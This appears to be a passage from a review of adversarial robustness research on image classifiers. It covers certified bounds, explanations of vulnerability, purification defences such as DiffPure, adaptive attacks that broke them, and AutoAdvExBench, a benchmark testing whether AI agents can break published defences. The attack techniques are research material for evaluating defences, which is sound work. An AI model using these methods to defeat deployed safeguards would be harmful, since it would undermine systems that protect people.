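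A certificate also covers only the norm it was proved for. A perturbation that changes every value by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, where d is the number of values, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. Covering 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the classifier would have to give the same label to 99.975 per cent of noisy copies to certify that radius.

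For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with σ = 1, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.81. A better analysis of the same probabilities cannot extend the guarantee, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the set of perturbations it can cover is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Larger pictures can stay recognisable under more noise, which offsets part of the shortfall.

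Adversarial patches require separate certificates. *CertMask* (2025) provides them for square patches that cover up to 3 per cent of an ImageNet picture. The guarantee holds whatever the patch contains, provided the rest of the picture is unchanged.

### Certified and measured accuracy compared

The table compares leading certified results on CIFAR-10 with accuracy under attack at the same norm and budget. The comparison figures come from different kinds of model, so the gaps are only a rough guide.

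| Norm and budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of that classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.08% (AD-CERT) | 79.21% | 72.41% (its adversarially trained teacher) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.39% (SortNet) | 54.84% | 73.71% (the RobustBench record) |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 65.5% (diffusion denoiser, 2022) | 91.2% | 76.36% (average of 20 ranked models) |

The ℓ2 certificate dates from 2022, and Hedayatnia and colleagues report improving on such results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents 32.7 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 as better than every method in its comparison, but Carlini and colleagues had already listed a higher figure, 39.8 per cent, for an ensemble from 2021.

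The widest gap, 33 points, is at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Results from the small networks of Melis and colleagues suggest that much of it comes from the size and training data of networks that current verifiers cannot handle. Their adversarially trained teacher reached 41.99 per cent under AutoAttack, 32 points below the record, which belongs to a far larger network trained on 300 million generated pictures. Switching from adversarial to certified training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about five points, and certified accuracy was less than one point below the result. Certified training also lowered the small network's clean accuracy by almost 20 points, a loss that larger networks might not avoid.

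## Why the vulnerability exists, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial and certified training both leave classifiers far less accurate under attack than on ordinary pictures. In 2018 several researchers argued that the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Others trace the vulnerability to patterns in the training pictures, or to the enormous range of images that a network assigns to a class. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on the cause.

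### Geometry and inevitability

The geometric argument is easiest to follow on a sphere. Suppose a region covers the southern half of a globe with a radius of 1. Extending it northwards by 0.05 adds 2.5 per cent of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture, the same extension enlarges the region from half the surface to at least 98.6 per cent. This effect, called concentration of measure, arises because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator.

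The isoperimetric inequality, a classic theorem, implies that any other region covering at least half the sphere grows at least as much. If the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the sphere, the points with other labels make up at least half, so almost every point on the sphere lies within 0.05 of one of them. If the members of the class are spread widely enough, most of them are that close to a wrong answer, whatever the shape of the boundary.

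Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this argument to the cube that contains every picture with values between 0 and 1. They considered a random picture from a class that takes up at most half of the cube. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example exists within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

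where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a typo that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.)

If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. With U = 1 and ε = 1.74, at most seven pictures in a million would be safe, even if the classifier made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is much weaker for budgets in the ℓ∞ norm.

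The guarantee also disappears quickly when a class does not fill the cube. Suppose its pictures are spread evenly but never use the brightest of the 255 steps in any value. U is then about 175,000, and the formula gives a probability below zero. Such a class would be no safer in practice, because the slightly smaller cube has the same geometry. But real photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube, where the theorem may not apply.

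*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether natural image classes are localised. For each class they computed the volume of the smallest box that contains its pictures and is aligned with the main directions in which those pictures vary. The table converts these volumes into the average width of a box along each dimension (a geometric mean), where the full cube has a width of 1.

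| Pictures | At 32 × 32 pixels | At 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Pictures from ten AI generators | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A box with an average width of 0.45 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. Data confined to such a small volume has so high a density that the inevitability formula gives meaningless negative probabilities for any realistic perturbation.

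The exact widths are less certain than the general finding. The calculation needs more pictures than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 36 to 100 altered copies of each original to reach at least 30,000 pictures per class. Pictures of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the number of pictures, and this could make the boxes look narrower than the classes are.

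Localisation removes the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable, but proving that they are avoidable would also require the classes to be well separated, which is generally too hard to check for real pictures. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already estimated concentration from real datasets and concluded that it could not be the only reason for the vulnerability.

### More pixels still help the attacker

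Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested how picture size affects vulnerability in practice. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, combining four designs with four kinds of training or defence. For each network they recorded the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly.

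The mean squared change required for an attack was smaller for larger pictures. For the most robust network at each size, it fell by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the AI-generated ones. For food, this meant a typical change of 4.5 grey levels per value at the smallest size and 1.9 at the largest. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation still rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the attacker had 39 times as many values to change.

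Tanay and Griffin had enlarged MNIST digits, adding pixels but no detail, and the attacker gained no such advantage. The attacker may therefore benefit from the fine detail that networks learn to use, rather than from the number of pixels itself. Shafahi and colleagues had likewise concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the data and its geometry or in the design of the networks.

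### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

If networks rely on faint detail, removing that reliance might make them less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a classification problem in which this must happen. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong measurement that equals the label 95 per cent of the time. It also has many weak measurements, say 10,000, each a random number with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

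Each weak measurement indicates the right label about 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 indicates it 99.9 per cent of the time, because their random parts cancel out. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can shift that average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, making a classifier that relies on it almost always wrong. The same change barely affects the strong measurement, so a classifier that uses only that measurement keeps its 95 per cent accuracy.

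No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, a typical input's strong measurement points to the right label and its weak ones point to the wrong label. The input then looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong measurement is misleading, as it is for 5 per cent of inputs. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of those misleading inputs wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the typical attacked inputs right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19 per cent. At 96 per cent clean accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent.

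This conflict is built into the problem, so more training data cannot remove it. Real photographs may be different, since extra training pictures have raised both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10. That improvement better fits another 2018 result, recounted in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), in which Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one. Both results can hold, since extra data may help for a long time before such a trade-off sets the limit.

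### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In 2019 much of the same MIT group looked for such fragile but useful signals in real pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label y:

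average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every picture:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images but stops being useful under adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, even if it is non-robust or people can't see it.

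The group's main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone could teach a network to classify:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Choose a new class t for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into the same other class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network answer t.
4. Label the altered picture as t. To a person it still shows the original object, so the label looks wrong.
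5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on those test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
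| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training pictures predicts the wrong class, so a network that learned only from the visible objects would fail on ordinary test pictures. This one got 43.7 per cent of them right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in natural pictures of the target class.

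A second experiment removed non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, the group started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the two produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered picture the training picture's label. Ordinary training on these altered pictures produced a network with considerable robustness on the original test set. When the group repeated the procedure using an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data.

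Non-robust features also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, which had puzzled researchers since 2013. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that imitates those patterns should fool many of those networks. The group trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Transferred perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

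### The replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently repeated the relabelling experiment with success.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, using only provably robust features. With random labels it reached 23.5 per cent on ordinary test pictures, so robust features explain a sizeable part of the 63.3 per cent. (Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with 88 per cent, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing, so the result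 for the fixed rule stands.

A second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), identifies a gap in the definition, which lets a feature count as non-robust merely because it mixes a useful, robust signal with a useless, fragile one. The fixed-rule experiment rules out such mixtures as the main explanation, because an attack on one would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the results would learn to link the useful part with the wrong class.

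Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. The attack looks for a picture x' that fools one network f into answering t while ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, still give the right class y:

minimise  loss(f, x', t) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x', y).

At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled a newly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation. Networks trained on the PGD pictures got 23.7 per cent of unmodified test pictures right, compared with 2.5 per cent for networks trained on the new kind.

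Nakkiran also built a dataset in which fragile features play no part. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a deep network was trained until it memorised the wrong labels, its prediction changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so in this case the vulnerability came from overfitting.

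In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is one case of a network learning from another network's errors. The MIT group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this supports their explanation. If a network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because of the green background, a second network trained on that error learns to link green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

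The group claimed that fixing a network's faults will not be enough while useful non-robust features remain in the data. They also said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling experiment and keeps the distinction, calling examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

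### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat", for example, includes images that look nothing like a cat. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

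They measure the size of the set by its number of dimensions. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions in which the samples vary:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, and variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because almost all the variation is then in one direction.

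The perceptual manifolds of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the manifolds had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions and natural pictures had about 20. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, matched as wide a range of images to a string of random letters as to "a photo of a bedroom".

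Salvatore and colleagues propose that this excess causes adversarial examples. If the set of images classified as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to an image in that set.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those manifolds. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250. In a network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from these three classes began to look like the animals. Samples from most other classes and networks looked like noise.

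This is a correlation, and the method may account for some of it. Each sample starts as noise, which varies in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to reach the 0.9 threshold, the sample is still almost pure noise and the measured dimension stays high. With networks that resist small changes, the samples have to move further from the noise. The threshold is also not equivalent across networks, since ordinary networks often give correct CIFAR-10 answers a probability above 0.95, while robust ones typically give 0.6 to 0.7. A stronger test would train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds and check whether they became more robust.

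In place of such a test, Salvatore and colleagues offer a toy model in which they can vary the dimension directly. The manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²,

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The model shows how extra dimensions can bring a set closer to every image.

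The toy model does not predict adversarial examples within the usual budget. Its squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. The radius R also matters as much as the dimension d. If R is close to zero, the formula gives a squared distance of 512 even when d = D, because a tiny ball is far from most images whatever its dimension.

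### Explanations that can hold together

Nakkiran's results show that useful features and faults can exist in the same network. The relabelling experiment contradicts only the view that all adversarial examples are faults.

The feature and dimension explanations may describe the same behaviour. A network that responds to many faint patterns will accept noise that contains them, which makes its perceptual manifold enormous. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks compress the whole manifold and do not merely ignore particular features, but a network that stopped using thousands of faint patterns at once might well show the same compression.

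Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also fit the feature explanation. The MIT group analysed two classes with bell-shaped distributions and found that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the distance implied by how much the data normally varies. In directions where pictures hardly vary, a change that is tiny by the attacker's norm is large relative to the normal variation, and a tilted boundary makes the classifier sensitive to changes in those directions.

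Network design may contribute too. Kai Wang, who designed a distance-based final layer for robust networks, attributes part of the vulnerability to the usual final layer. Under a small attack, an ordinarily trained network stayed much more accurate with a simple distance-based layer than with the usual one. That comparison used a single gradient attack, so it may overstate the benefit.

Of the proposed explanations, the claim that adversarial examples are strictly inevitable fits natural images least well, because they do not meet its assumptions. Geometry can still make small changes to an image more effective without making adversarial examples unavoidable for every possible classifier.

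### Comparing robust networks with people

If adversarial training stops networks from using patterns that people cannot see, robust networks should classify pictures more like people do, and some evidence supports this. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks highlight parts of a picture that make sense to people. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the perturbations in some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures also swayed people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported in 2023 that images optimised to control adversarially trained networks also affected people's behaviour.

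Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November. They took four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 42 to 62 per cent and searched for images to which two of them assigned different classes with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". To keep the images recognisable, they searched only the outputs of an image generator. They made 1,008 such images and had 60 people choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

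Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, about the 50 per cent expected by chance. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only about half the time.

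The experiment's design partly determines this result. On every image the two classifiers gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so the four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be about 50 per cent. One classifier could still have scored far above the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached at least 85.5 per cent. The experiment found that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more than the others did.

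On images designed to make other pairs of classifiers disagree, the four robust networks agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the images, averaged 67.3 per cent. Pairs of people agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. Robust networks therefore have a good deal in common with human vision, but people agree with each other more. A search that targets a particular network finds many more cases where it disagrees with people.

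Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and some of their images lay outside that region.

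## Image-cleaning defences and automated attack research, 2018 to 2026

Purification tries to clean each picture before it reaches the classifier, whereas adversarial training changes the classifier itself. A purifier that worked could protect networks already in use without retraining them, and its designer would not need to know the attacker's norm or budget. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked a set of defences that included two early purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Later purifiers used better image models, but their robustness was harder to measure.

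### A denoiser guided by the classifier

The most direct approach is to train a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained such a network on attacked ImageNet pictures, each paired with its original x. At first they trained it to make the cleaned picture x̂ match x pixel by pixel.

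When the attacker could change each value by up to 16 grey levels, this denoiser cut the average pixel error by more than 60 per cent, but the classifier, Inception-v3, was no more accurate than without denoising. Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned and original pictures. The small difference left after denoising grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was almost as large as the effect of the full attack.

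They therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's logits Z instead of the pixels, by minimising the sum of the absolute differences:

loss = ‖Z(x̂) − Z(x)‖₁.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly. The attacks targeted classifiers without a denoiser.

| Denoiser | Unaltered pictures | Attacked, up to 4 levels | Attacked, up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
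| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Trained to match pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Trained to match logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |

The denoiser trained on logits produced cleaned pictures that were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked pictures were. It removed some of the perturbation but also added changes that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. The difference between the attacked and cleaned pictures is therefore a poor estimate of what the attacker added.

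A similar denoiser won Google Brain's 2017 defence competition, which 107 teams entered. Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but they acknowledged in a footnote that the attacker in these tests did not know about the denoiser.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. The denoiser is a neural network with no random steps, so standard PGD could compute gradients through both. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to zero, and targeted attacks produced the chosen class every time. They also reduced accuracy to zero against Pixel Deflection, a defence that swaps random pixels for nearby ones before denoising. They argued that a defence has little value if it only protects against attackers who are unaware of it.

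### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

Liao and colleagues' denoiser had to learn what perturbations look like. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, avoided this with DiffPure, which buries the perturbation in random noise and uses a diffusion model to remove both. The model has learned only from ordinary pictures. DiffPure has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the attacked picture, as the certified defences with diffusion models do.
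2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that noise level to zero. It removes the noise in many small steps, with a little fresh randomness in each.
3. Give the resulting picture to an ordinary classifier.

The designer sets the noise level by choosing a time t*, where 0 means no noise and 1 means almost pure noise. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about 41 grey levels, compared with a perturbation of at most 8. A higher t* hides the perturbation better but destroys more of the picture.

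Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of attacked and ordinary pictures closer together. Their theorem does not establish that the two distributions are close enough at t* = 0.1 for the classifier to be right. Unlike the certified defences, DiffPure does not take a vote over many noisy copies, so the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

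In its first tests, DiffPure reached 70.64 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with one classifier and 71.29 per cent with a larger one, higher than the adversarially trained networks in the comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 40.93 to 44.39 per cent, depending on the classifier. It also seemed to protect against several kinds of attack at once. In another CIFAR-10 test, it kept 70.0 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9 per cent under ℓ2 attacks and 55.0 per cent when the attacker slightly warped the image. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0, 19.2 and 4.8 per cent under the same three attacks.

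### Gradients through the diffusion model

To attack DiffPure directly, an attacker needs the gradient through every cleaning step. The usual way to compute it is to store the intermediate results of each run of the diffusion model, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a 2-gigabyte model that needs up to 25 gigabytes for only five steps.

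Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method. It stores only the final picture and solves a second equation in the opposite direction to reconstruct the intermediate pictures and compute the gradient. The method is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, and the resulting errors can produce a gradient that does not match the cleaning process the defence ran.

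Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The surrogate is short enough to compute its gradient in the usual way. They then tested the resulting pictures on the full defence. They also compared AutoAttack with PGD that averages each gradient over 20 random runs. The CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure at 8/255 show that both choices mattered:

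| Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as first reported | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| PGD with averaging | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with averaging | Surrogate | 46.84% |

DiffPure's 46.84 per cent is only slightly higher than the 44.04 per cent of the adversarially trained network from 2017. Its protection against ℓ2 changes held up much better. With a budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45 per cent, close to the 78.58 per cent that Nie and colleagues had reported.

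Tests of other purifiers had relied on BPDA, which usually assumes that cleaning barely changes the picture. Lee and Kim's attacks reduced accuracy with GDMP, a diffusion purifier, from 75.59 per cent under BPDA to 24.06 per cent. Accuracy with DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18 per cent to zero. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA works better against simple filters because blurring or JPEG compression barely changes an ordinary picture, as BPDA assumes, whereas a diffusion purifier visibly alters even unattacked pictures. It also finds that purifiers seldom restore the original picture and more often smooth the perturbation.

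Later evaluations computed the full gradient without a surrogate. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), recent studies do this with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. With full gradients, *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure at 45.83 per cent. It compares this with 51.13 per cent under Lee and Kim's method and gives the original figure as 71.29 per cent, so the comparison is probably for the larger classifier. These studies usually test 512 pictures, so the sampling error is about two percentage points and small differences between their results mean little.

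Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure scored 70.64 per cent with randomness in the backward process and only 39.86 per cent without it. They suggested that the randomness made the defence stronger. Given the later results, it may instead have mainly weakened their attack.

It can also make a defence look too weak. In a test on 64 pictures for *Keep It Real* (2025), a full-gradient attack reduced a diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1 per cent. But the purifier sometimes gets an unattacked picture wrong by chance, so a worst-case count over 100 attack steps may include errors the attack did not cause. Even this small test ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors, which discourages thorough evaluation.

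### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, sought robustness without either adversarial training or a generative model. They drew on the way small eye movements give a person many slightly different views of the same object. Their defence combines three ideas:

- **Several resolutions.** The defence makes copies of a CIFAR picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them to the same size and gives them all to the network together. It adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.
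- **Several layers.** Small classifiers read the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the last layer answer "car" for a dog, earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog.
- **A vote that limits outliers.** A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' logits so that one very confident layer cannot decide the answer alone.

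CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from all the values for that class. The final score for a class is its median across the layers or, in the released code, its third-highest value. Suppose that three layers give these logits, and an attacker has fooled only layer C:

| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog after CrossMax subtraction | Car after CrossMax subtraction |
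|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 30 | −29 | 0 |

Averaging the original logits gives 4 for dog and 11.7 for car, so layer C makes the answer "car" even though the other two layers favour "dog". The medians after subtraction are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer remains "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78 and 51 per cent, both above the records at the time. They also found that attacks on the network produced pictures that looked to people like the target class, which they took as a sign of robustness because perturbations for ordinary networks look like noise.

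Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. The random changes to the input made the loss jump up and down over short distances, and CrossMax added to the masking. In the example above, the car score of −2 comes from layer B alone, so its gradient gives the attacker no information about how to change layer A. Zhang and colleagues also altered the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation's attack found one only 60 per cent of the time.

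To get a useful gradient, they computed perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged the layers, then applied them to the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table shows how accuracy fell as they strengthened the attack, measured on 100 test pictures from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
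| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and draws, and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack, picture by picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues trained their network with the public code, so the starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below the claimed 72 per cent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger networks or the adversarially trained ones, so the 78 per cent claim has not been tested in the same way. The results still show that a network can have readable perturbations but little robustness.

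The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its 8/255 limit on changes to the picture. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and obtained the figures above after correcting it. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program.

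Fort tested a stronger network that combined 54 layers and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 with the correct budget. This is better than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6 per cent, but less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. It compares this with DiffPure's original 71.29 per cent, which was also measured with AutoAttack's version for random defences. Lee and Kim had published a lower figure for DiffPure three years earlier. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD, but they averaged each gradient over only five random draws, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack kept improving up to about 100 draws. The new network may be robust, but it needs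 a stronger test.

### Can AI agents break defences?

Zhang and colleagues observed that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known techniques thoroughly and rarely requires new ideas. That makes it a natural task for AI agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark made from published defences, to measure how well agents can break them.

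Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers from ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and the language model GPT-4o selected 1,652 that might describe defences. Manual checks left 211 papers with distinct defences and public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team also added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences as short, clear exercises.

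For each defence, an agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures and must return altered versions within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or 0.3 for MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures (robust accuracy) is less than half its accuracy on the originals (clean accuracy).

A program can check the result without human judgement by measuring the size of each change, running the defence on the altered pictures and counting the correct answers. The agent's explanation and method do not affect the score. Many other research tasks lack such a test. For example, no simple count can establish whether a new theory is useful.

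With this threshold, even a perfect attacker might also not score 100 per cent. The adversarially trained network from 2017, for example, keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under the best attack in RobustBench, so it would count as unbroken. Carlini and colleagues add that a successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether a defence works, because some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

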